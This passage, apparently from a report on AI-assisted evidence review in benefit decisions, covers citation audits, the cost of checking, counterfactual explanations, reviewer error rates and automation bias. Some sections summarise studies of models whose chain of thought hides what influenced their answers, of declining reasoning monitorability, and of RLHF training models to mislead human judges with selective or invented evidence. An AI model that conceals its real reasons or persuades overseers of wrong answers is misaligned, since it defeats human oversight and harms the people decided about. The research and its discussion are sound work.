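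Those last two figures suggest that the failures cluster. If a typical answer had five statements and unsupported ones fell at random, only 17% of answers would have none (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), but slightly more than half had none. Five is a guess. If failures cluster, though, an officer who finds one bad reference should check the rest of the page.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited nine public AI search and research tools in August 2025, using 303 questions. For each answer they drew up two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the first, Cᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer cites source j for statement i, and 0 if not. In the second, Fᵢⱼ is 1 if source j actually supports statement i. Then

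citation accuracy = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ / Σ Cᵢⱼ

citation thoroughness = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ / Σ Fᵢⱼ.

In their example, an answer makes seven citations, and in four of them the source supports the statement. The grids contain ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10. A fact that no statement mentions has no row in either grid, so a summary of Mrs Lind's file could leave out the gate and still score 100% on both measures.

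Among the deep research tools, which consult many sources and write a long report, citation accuracy ranged from 50.3% for Gemini to 79.1% for GPT-5. It was 31.4% for GPT-5's ordinary web search. The share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported was 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research and 97.5% for Perplexity's. More than half of the questions were leading questions on contested topics, and the AI judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). Small differences between products therefore mean little, but the gap between 12.5% and 97.5% is too large for these limitations to explain.

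Many research tools consist of several AI agents that pass notes to one another, and more recent work has looked at where in these systems errors arise. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared what each agent wrote with what it had received, in three open-source systems. Agents that summarised or excerpted one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62.0% of its sampled sentences. Of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% came from the main agent, which assembles the text. Roughly 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its notes did not support. The rest were citation errors, such as leaving out a reference or citing only some of the sources a sentence drew on.

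The human check on these figures covered only 50 sentences, and the AI judge gave the same label as people on 76% of them. The pattern is still relevant to case files such as Mrs Lind's, which holds several separate documents and so is more like a set of search results than one long text. An office might get better references by having the AI summarise each document separately, although merging those summaries could bring the problem back.

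An answer with more references is not necessarily more reliable. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) audited chatbots answering questions about the news. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate (84.7%) but got 93.7% of its answers right, compared with 85.0% for GPT-5, which had a citation rate of 97.8%.

### Whether readers open references, and what links change

Most people don't open the cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports panel data on Google users in which 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview (Google's AI-written answer above the search results) led to a click on a source it cited. Many of these people presumably wanted a quick fact, and nobody had asked them to check the answer.

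Researchers using a scientific literature tool clicked more, but they clicked less often in the weaker reports, where checking would have done most good. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives an average click rate of 5.5% for links in reports that an AI judge rated highly, and 3.8% in reports it rated poorly.

Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine systems, without mentioning the references. Even with ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, the students hovered over only about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. Opening references may not be enough. In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants who got references spent longer on the first answer and clicked more, but invalid links in that answer had no significant effect on how much they trusted it.

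None of these people had to sign a decision about someone else, as an officer does, so an officer has more reason to check the references. An office could find out whether its officers check them by logging which references they open.

Links placed right beside the text can help a great deal. Kambhamettu and colleagues gave 20 people medical notes with AI summaries that contained real GPT-4 errors, and asked questions they could answer correctly only by noticing the error. People answered 12.5% of these correctly without links and 70% with them, and were significantly faster with links. On summaries that specialists had already verified, correct answers rose from 75% to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment favoured links because the notes were short and each question drew attention to the faulty passage. The errors were contradictions and unsupported additions, so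 the result doesn't show that links help people find omissions.

Highlighting can also save time. In *HoT* (2025), a model marked which facts in a question its answer relied on, and people judged whether the answer was right in nearly 25% less time than with unmarked answers. But faster judgements aren't necessarily more accurate, and the same paper cites a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues in which poor highlights reduced people's accuracy.

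The *FactReview* study found the largest gain. Ten graduate students reviewed 36 papers. With the tool's report, they found 9.4 problems per paper in 24.8 minutes, compared with 5.6 in 95.6 minutes when working alone. The researchers built their list of known problems partly from claims the tool had extracted, which gives the tool an advantage. The report also lists the problems for the reviewer, so links to evidence can explain only some of the improvement.

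### What checking costs

If Mrs Lind's summary contained 30 claims, and the officer needed 1.5 minutes to open each reference, read the passage and compare the two, checking would take 45 minutes. Reading the whole 64-page file at a minute a page would take 64 minutes. Checking would therefore save him 19 minutes, but he would not yet have looked for anything the summary left out.

Checking n claims at t minutes each costs more than reading P pages at r minutes each whenever

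n × t > P × r.

With these numbers, checking the summary of a 45-page file takes as long as reading the file. For a 20-page file, checking the summary would take more than twice as long as reading.

If the reviewer plans to both check the claims and read the file, the order matters. Checking the claims first takes 109 minutes in total. If he reads the file first, he might need only 20 seconds to compare each claim with what he remembers, which would cut the total to 74 minutes. So when an omission could reverse the decision, he would do better to start with the file, though the summary then saves him no time.

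He could also check fewer claims. Checking six that bear directly on the 50-metre rule would take him nine minutes. But if he picks six at random and three of the thirty are wrong, he has about an even chance of missing all three.

Researchers often report longer checking times than 1.5 minutes per claim would suggest. The specialists who worked with Kambhamettu and colleagues typically took 10 to 25 minutes to check a 150-word summary of a 300-word note, which most people could read in a couple of minutes. That time included checking every link and proposing corrections. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that evaluating and fact-checking AI answers took 10 to 30 minutes per review in one set of medical reviews and 15 to 60 in another. The 60 scientific papers that Yue and colleagues annotated in full contained 7,300 claims, or about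 122 each. At 1.5 minutes per claim, checking one paper would take about three hours.

Rasheed and colleagues want developers to measure this "audit effort" alongside accuracy, because they think the main burden on a careful reader is tracing claims rather than reading. An office could measure it before buying a tool by timing a few officers on real files.

References save the most time when the record is long and the decision depends on only a few claims. Reading a 600-page file would take the officer ten hours, while checking 30 claims would still take 45 minutes. But he would leave far more pages unread, and any of them could contain a detail like the garden gate, so he would need to spend some of the time he saved reading the documents most likely to matter, such as the interview transcript.

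## Whether an explanation helps the reviewer find a wrong conclusion

An officer who can open only a few pages of a long file has to guess which ones could change the result. An explanation from the AI might direct him to those pages, but it might also persuade him that the refusal is right and they aren't worth opening. Whether explanations help is hard to judge partly because people use "explanation" to mean at least three different things.

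### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose the clerk who took Mrs Lind's first phone call wrote "Sounds fit to me" on the cover sheet of her file. The AI reads the whole file, including the remark, and recommends refusal.

A justification gives reasons from the evidence for accepting the conclusion: "She told the interviewer that she walks 200 metres to a shop (page 31), and the limit is 50 metres." The officer can open page 31, where he will read about the gate. How the system reached its answer makes no difference to this check, and he would do the same if a colleague had written the sentence.

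A causal account states what produced the output. An accurate one might read, "The clerk's remark made a refusal much more likely." The officer would learn that the system had relied on poor evidence of how far the applicant can walk. He still wouldn't know whether she qualifies, since a system can reach the right answer for a bad reason.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output: "If the recorded walking distance had been 80 metres, the claim would have succeeded." This gives the officer a reason to check the recorded distance first, but it doesn't show whether the record is right.

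A language model can write any of the three kinds on request. When a screen shows "Reason for refusal" followed by a fluent sentence, the officer may not be able to tell which kind he is reading.

### The nearest case with the other answer

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions, partly because an organisation can do so without disclosing how its model works. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if her income had been £45,000.

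Let x be the entries the model received, f(x) its answer, y′ the answer the person wanted, and d(x, x′) a measure of how far apart two sets of entries are. The counterfactual is the nearest x′ for which the model gives the other answer:

x* = arg min d(x, x′), over all x′ with f(x′) = y′.

For a model that produces a numerical score, Wachter and colleagues find it by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

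The squared term penalises a score that misses the target, and d penalises moving away from the person's real entries. They increase λ until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of entry k, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. A change then counts as large only if it is large by the standards of that entry. This measure also tends to alter few entries, which keeps the explanation short.

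Suppose the office uses a small model with two entries: w, the walking distance in metres, and s, the number of falls in the past year. The model's output is "award" when w − 30s ≤ 50 and "refuse" otherwise. Mrs Lind's entries are w = 200 and s = 1, which gives 170, so the output is "refuse". Suppose also that the median absolute deviations are 60 metres for w and 1 fall for s.

- Changing only the distance, she would need w = 80, at a cost of 120/60 = 2.
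- Changing only the falls, she would need s = 5, at a cost of 4/1 = 4.

Mixed changes cost something in between. The nearest counterfactual is therefore 80 metres and one fall, which gives the sentence about 80 metres above.

If the office had compared raw numbers instead, 4 falls would have been a smaller change than 120 metres. The explanation would have been "If you had fallen five times, the claim would have succeeded", and the officer might have checked her falls record. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with data on law students. With an unadjusted distance, their method made large changes to students' earlier grades and small ones to their exam scores, and one counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6. They recommend giving several counterfactuals where that would be more informative. In this case, doing so could direct the officer to both entries.

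On most days Mrs Lind walks about ten metres. With w = 10, the model would have computed −20 and awarded the allowance. But the counterfactual depends only on the model and the entries it was given, so a claimant who really walks 200 metres every day and has fallen once would receive the same explanation. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such statements describe only the decision-maker's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality".

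Mrs Lind can supply the missing fact herself, because she knows how far she walks. Helping people to contest inaccurate data is one of the uses that Wachter and colleagues propose. Someone who doesn't know which records mattered may otherwise have to check all of them. (Whether the law entitles her to an explanation is a separate question.)

A counterfactual can also expose a criterion that should not have counted. In the law school data, a small neural network predicted first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. According to the counterfactual for one Black student, the model would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored higher on the exam and been white. A reviewer could see from this that something was wrong with the model without checking the student's file.

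The method is harder to apply to a language model reading a 64-page file, because the file has no fixed list of entries. An office could delete the sentence about the shop and run the system again to see whether the refusal persists. Since outputs vary between runs, the office would have to repeat this many times for each sentence it tested.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it accurately represents what produced the output. The justification from page 31 is quite plausible, but if the result depended on the clerk's remark, it is unfaithful, even though Mrs Lind did say what it attributes to her. A printout of a large model's numerical weights would be faithful but useless to the officer.

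Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets someone check the answer. People often reach a conclusion quickly and work out their reasons afterwards, and those reasons can still be good.

That seems right for the officer, who has one claim to decide and can test a justification against the file wherever it came from. But the office needs to know whether clerks' remarks are causing refusals. If they are, everyone with an unfriendly remark on the cover sheet is at risk, and a plausible justification from each person's file would hide the pattern. Fok and Weld accept that explanations may be more useful for auditing and debugging a system than for deciding individual cases.

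### Whether models state what influenced them

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought appears to show what caused the answer, and researchers have tested whether it does. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to one answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. Among the cases where the cue changed the answer, they count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

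In an influential test of this kind by Chen and colleagues (2025), acknowledgement rates were as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, including flattery of a user's opinion, visual patterns, metadata and information about how the answer would be graded. Faithfulness varied with the model's architecture, its training and the kind of hint, so an office can't assume that a rate measured on one model applies to the one it uses.

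How often a model's reasoning discloses that it followed a cue also depends on where the cue appears and whether it is explicit. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) gave 15 models cues about which answer someone would prefer. The cues were explicit or implicit, and came either in the user's message or in a tool result, which is text that a program returns to the model while it works. For all 15 models, when an answer followed the preference, the reasoning was less likely to state the decision to follow it if the cue was implicit rather than explicit, or if it came in a tool result rather than a user message.

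In evidence review, a system that opens case files with a search tool would receive the clerk's remark in a tool result, and "Sounds fit to me" only implies a preference for refusal. Both features make the system's reasoning less likely to mention the remark's influence. But the experiment was about preferences rather than case files, so the rates may differ here.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as acknowledging a cue. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) did not count a chain of thought that mentioned the cue without giving it as a reason for the answer. According to the same study, written reasoning can steer a model towards its answer and still omit much of what decided it. An officer might therefore read reasoning that affected the result and still miss the clerk's remark.

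Another approach is to remove part of a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied this test to four models on four invented tasks, with 100 examples of each. The researchers call the reasoning of three of the models largely "decorative". For those three, some of the highest rates of change, 28% to 35%, came from reviews with conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". The fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, changed its answer at least 66% of the time on every task.

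Mrs Lind's file also contains conflicting cues, so a model's reasoning may matter more there than in a one-sided case. But a low score on this test doesn't prove the stated reasons were false. If three passages each justify a refusal, removing any one of them will leave the answer unchanged.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are old models by now, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased. (Monitorability is how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning.)

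An officer should distrust the recommendation if the chain of thought gives the clerk's remark as a reason, but he learns very little about whether the remark mattered if the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Many early experiments found that people decided more accurately when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI alone was more accurate in these experiments than people were, with or without its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51.1% right, the AI got 87.0%, and people with the AI's help got 74.6%. The explanations may have helped only by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

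Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to separate persuasion from understanding. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or a short written argument. Each condition had about 100 people.

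People helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve their results further. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, people who saw the recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw highlights for the AI's chosen answer scored 88%. Explanations written by a person did not help significantly either.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions, because they accepted more of the AI's mistakes, but about five points more accurate on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, and that people relied on the AI less after noticing a few.

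Participants learned after every item whether they had been right. An officer rarely finds out so quickly, if at all, so he would have fewer chances to learn that the explanations can mislead him.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, attribute results like these to the effort of checking. In Bansal's experiments, a typical review took about 17 seconds to judge, so studying the explanation could hardly save any effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that people would use an explanation to check the AI if that was much easier than doing the task themselves.

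In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five, which made it about as accurate as people working alone. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

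In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no notable difference. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could see the path. When the researchers wrote the path out as directions ("left, up, right"), which are laborious to follow, people relied on the AI as much as they did with no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

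In an exploratory version, the highlight turned blue after the path crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version. This approach also requires the system to identify its own mistake, in which case it could correct the mistake instead of flagging it.

The mazes are a favourable case because every wrong explanation contained a visible fault, such as a path that crossed a wall. The justification for refusing Mrs Lind has no visible fault, so the officer sees the problem only if he reads the rest of her answer.

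### Explanations that allow verification

An explanation that is easy to check is not enough if the check can't settle whether the AI's conclusion is right. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people do better than either they or the AI would alone only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. They compare a question about where Albert Einstein was born with one about whether a film review is positive. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source settles where Einstein was born. In the film review, the AI highlights real praise for the special effects, but the critic goes on to call the film terrible. Mrs Lind's case is closer to the film review, because applying a rule about "most days" depends on everything in the file that bears on her walking.

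In their maze example, one valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none. To check which of three exits is nearest, people would need to see the shortest path to each, because a path to one proves nothing about the other two. A comparable explanation for a refusal would give the best evidence for and against the claim, but the officer would still depend on the system to have found both.

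Fok and Weld also work out what verification is worth. Suppose an AI names the right category for only 10% of images, but its explanations let people recognise every correct answer. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept those answers and solve the rest unaided:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82.

Even a poor AI adds two points to accuracy, but most of the accuracy still comes from the person doing the task. Likewise, an officer who rejects a bad justification still has to decide the claim from the file.

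To support their theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments. In the five where they judged that explanations allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, which include Bansal's, they did, but they did just as well without the explanations. This pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and classifying a few tasks differently would weaken the support for it.

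More recent experiments with language models fit the theory fairly well. The links in Kambhamettu's experiment and the reports in Yue's helped people find more errors by giving them evidence to check each claim against. *HoT* supports the theory less strongly, since the benefit of its highlights was speed. None of these studies tested an explanation that was accurate but left out the decisive fact, which is what the officer would face.

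### Models trained on approval

How developers train a model may affect how persuasive its wrong answers are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. If people rate a wrong answer highly because it sounds right, the training rewards the model for sounding right.

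*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the main task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge whether the model's answer was correct. They could consult the passages, but these averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far more than most people can read carefully in that time.

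Training barely improved the models' correctness, but it raised human approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% under the other. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The pattern was similar in a programming task in which ten students judged code.

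Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for these experiments and dispute the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answers to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could reward answers only for sounding correct.

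Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two rewards on the reading task. With a newer model, full passages and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer became less accurate as its reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy still did not fall as its reward rose. So the original result seems to depend on details of the set-up. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges or retrain the programming model. They think the reported effects are probably much too large but still find the general risk plausible.

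An office could reproduce this fault. Suppose officers rate each summary with a thumbs up or down, without opening the file, and the supplier uses the ratings to improve the system. The officers would be filling the role of the reward model that was not given the passage. They would approve the summary of Mrs Lind's file because it is clear and agrees with the recommendation, and the supplier would train the next version to write more like it.

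## How often reviewers catch AI errors, and why they miss them

An officer who approves a clear summary without opening the file is unlikely to notice its errors. Researchers use planted-error tests to measure how often reviewers catch errors. They put known errors into AI outputs, give the outputs to reviewers and count how many errors the reviewers catch.

### Planted-error tests

In a study Biro and colleagues published in 2025, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area worked through 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by an AI. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft. The average physician missed two thirds of them, and only one physician addressed all four. In a survey, 90%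 agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Many of these physicians edited the draft without properly correcting the error. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 physicians left each error insufficiently corrected, but that physicians sent only 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts entirely unedited. So for each wrong draft, roughly four to eight physicians changed something and still didn't properly fix the error. An edit therefore doesn't show that the reviewer checked the facts.

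Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a test by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The test shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

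Trials with language models have found harm too. In one that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians could consult a model while working on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

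*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians in dermatology who used CORA, an assistant that answers questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and gave a final answer. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these cases and changed it in 17.

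Nearly all of those 17 cases involved a citation that the physician found convincing. When physicians thought none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so a physician who already liked CORA's answer may have read its sources generously. Still, a citation could easily mislead a reviewer of Mrs Lind's summary in the same way, because page 31 does mention 200 metres.

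Some studies have found much less deference. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, reports pure automation bias, as the study defines it, about 7% of the time.

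Part of this spread comes from how researchers count. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainees reading breast images, counts a response as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone. Chanda and colleagues looked only at physicians who had been right to begin with, which better measures the AI's effect on them. The tasks also differ, and a pathologist who finds a slide easy has little reason to follow a wrong suggestion.

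None of these tests asked people to review a summary of a long file, which is what Mrs Lind's officer has to do. The closest evidence is probably the experiment by Kambhamettu and colleagues, in which people without links to the source rarely noticed the errors in a summary. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and noted 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI. In one, the AI attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease. The rater checked the full record and found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and that the repeat blood test hadn't happened yet. The AI's explanation was plausible, so a rater who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it. The researchers had not planted these errors, so the number that raters missed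 is unknown.

### When review removes most of the errors

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a frequently repeated finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper cites this while discussing how clinicians approve AI-drafted notes, so a reader might well conclude that a doctor who looks over a draft will catch nearly everything.

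*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes, dictated in 2016 at two American healthcare organisations, through two rounds of review. In the software's raw transcripts, 138 notes (63.6%) had at least one clinically significant error. After professional transcriptionists edited the transcripts, 32 notes (14.7%) still had one. After the physicians who had dictated the notes reviewed and signed them, 17 (7.8%) did. Of the 121 notes cleared of significant errors, the transcriptionists cleared 106 and the physicians 15.

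The transcriptionists evidently had the recording, because they marked passages they couldn't make out. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the physicians played it back, but the physicians had spoken the words themselves. The transcriptionists could therefore compare the text with the audio, and the physicians could compare it with their memory of what they had said, but an officer who has only the one-page summary has nothing to compare it with.

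The errors were also easier to see than many of a language model's. The software turned "driving a Camry" into "driving an Academy", which hardly anyone would read without stopping. (It made dangerous and fluent mistakes as well, such as adding "no" before "distal biliary obstruction".)

Even with these advantages, some physicians can't have read closely what they signed, because sixteen signed notes still contained blanks that transcriptionists had left for them to fill in. In three of these notes, the missing word was clinically significant. The study is good evidence for review by someone who has the source record, particularly someone whose whole job is to compare the note with that record, but weak evidence for a quick look by the person who signs.

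### Whether people miss omissions more often

In the one direct comparison of omissions and objective errors, Biro's patient-message test, physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of each, according to Fox and colleagues. This doesn't support the view, shared by Williams and by O'Kane and colleagues, that omissions may be harder to catch than false statements. But the test had only four wrong drafts, so one glaring omission or one very subtle false statement could have hidden a difference.

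A small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews suggests how an omission might do harm even when the reviewer has all the evidence. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts, and could see the whole image both times. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. An officer who has all 64 pages open might likewise pass over the garden gate because the summary left it out. The drop may be smaller in ordinary screening, because the researchers deliberately filled the test with AI errors.

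The gap between catching false statements and catching omissions is much clearer when the checker is a language model. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of such a checker on pairs of notes, one sound and one flawed. The checkers told them apart 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, and 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would score 50%. An office shouldn't assume from this that its officers do or don't share the weakness.

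### Scoring a reviewer

Judging a reviewer requires counting false alarms as well as caught errors, because someone who rejects every output will catch every error. One of the checkers that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 40.3% of the notes with an omission, a higher rate than Biro's physicians achieved, but it also flagged 31.8% of the notes with nothing missing.

A proper score needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that he marks as wrong. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that deals with telling signals from noise, combines them into one measure of how well he can tell wrong outputs from correct ones:

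d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.3) is about −0.52 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. If a reviewer flags wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, d′ is 0 and his flags are no better than chance. The checker that flagged 40.3% of wrong outputs and 31.8% of correct ones has a d′ of only 0.23.

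Suppose an office's AI produces 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong ones (H) and 2% of the correct ones (F). He catches 30 wrong conclusions, misses 70, and rejects 18 of the 900 correct ones. If every rejection reverses the decision, the office makes 70 + 18 = 88 wrong decisions, compared with 100 without him. His d′ is −0.52 + 2.05, or about 1.5.

The office might ask him to be more suspicious. If his ability to distinguish correct conclusions from wrong ones stays the same (a d′ of 1.5) and he now rejects 20% of the correct conclusions, he will catch about 75 of the 100 wrong ones. But he will also reverse 180 correct conclusions, which, with the 25 or so errors he misses, makes about 205 wrong decisions. At this d′, no level of suspicion gets the total much below 87. If the office could double his d′ to 3, for instance by giving him evidence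 he can check, the total could fall to about 34.

This assumes that rejecting a conclusion reverses it. A suspicious reviewer is far more useful if a rejection instead sends the file to someone who reads it in full and usually decides correctly, because the 180 false alarms then take extra reading time but harm few people.

Whether review helps at all depends on how often the AI is wrong. If p is the share of wrong conclusions, a reviewer who reverses what he rejects reduces the number of errors only when

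p × H > (1 − p) × F.

If a reviewer catches 30% of wrong conclusions (H) and rejects 2% of correct ones (F), review reduces the total number of errors only when the AI is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. Suppose the supplier improves the system until only 50 of 1,000 conclusions are wrong. The same reviewer catches 15 of those and rejects 19 correct ones, so the total rises from 50 errors to 54.

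### Why an override rate proves little

An office seldom knows H or F, because it doesn't know which of its AI's conclusions are wrong. What it can easily count is the share that reviewers override, which is

p × H + (1 − p) × F.

Reviewers who catch every error can have the same override rate as reviewers who miss almost all of them. Suppose reviewers in two offices each override 20 of 1,000 conclusions. In the first office, 20 conclusions were wrong and the reviewers overrode all of them. In the second, 100 were wrong, and the reviewers caught 2 of them and rejected 18 correct ones. Both offices have an override rate of 2%, but the first has no wrong decisions left and the second has 116, made up of the 98 errors its reviewers missed and the 18 correct conclusions they rejected.

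A high override rate is also poor evidence that reviewers are catching errors. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, when radiologists disagreed with the AI about a mammogram, they were wrong 70% of the time. Many clinicians report editing AI drafts heavily. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI's draft replies, and that the drafts nearly always needed editing before being sent. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of those using AI scribes said they correct nearly all of the notes, and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. Some of the edits were probably matters of style, and without knowing how many notes were wrong, nobody can tell which group reviews them better.

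Planting errors solves this problem, because the office then knows which outputs are wrong. The office needs to plant many errors, because a reviewer who catches 6 of 20 could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%. It also needs outputs it knows to be correct, so that it can measure false alarms. A reviewer who catches all the errors or none has no usable d′, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. Statisticians usually fix this by adding a half to the count and one to the total, so that 4 out of 4 becomes 4.5 out of 5.

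### Why reviewers miss errors

Researchers have proposed several reasons why reviewers accept wrong outputs. The evidence is better for some of them than for others.

One reason reviewers miss errors is anchoring, where a conclusion someone meets early pulls later judgements towards it. If the officer sees "Refuse" first, he may read page 31 to find out whether it fits a refusal, and the 200 metres does. *Stuck on Suggestions* supports this, although its pathologists seem to have anchored on their own views. They formed those views before they saw the AI's suggestions, and were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted them, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. An officer who sees the AI's conclusion before forming his own may be just as reluctant to give it up, although the experiment doesn't show that. Seeing the AI's view first is not always harmful. *AI Consilium* (2026)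 cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion first or second.

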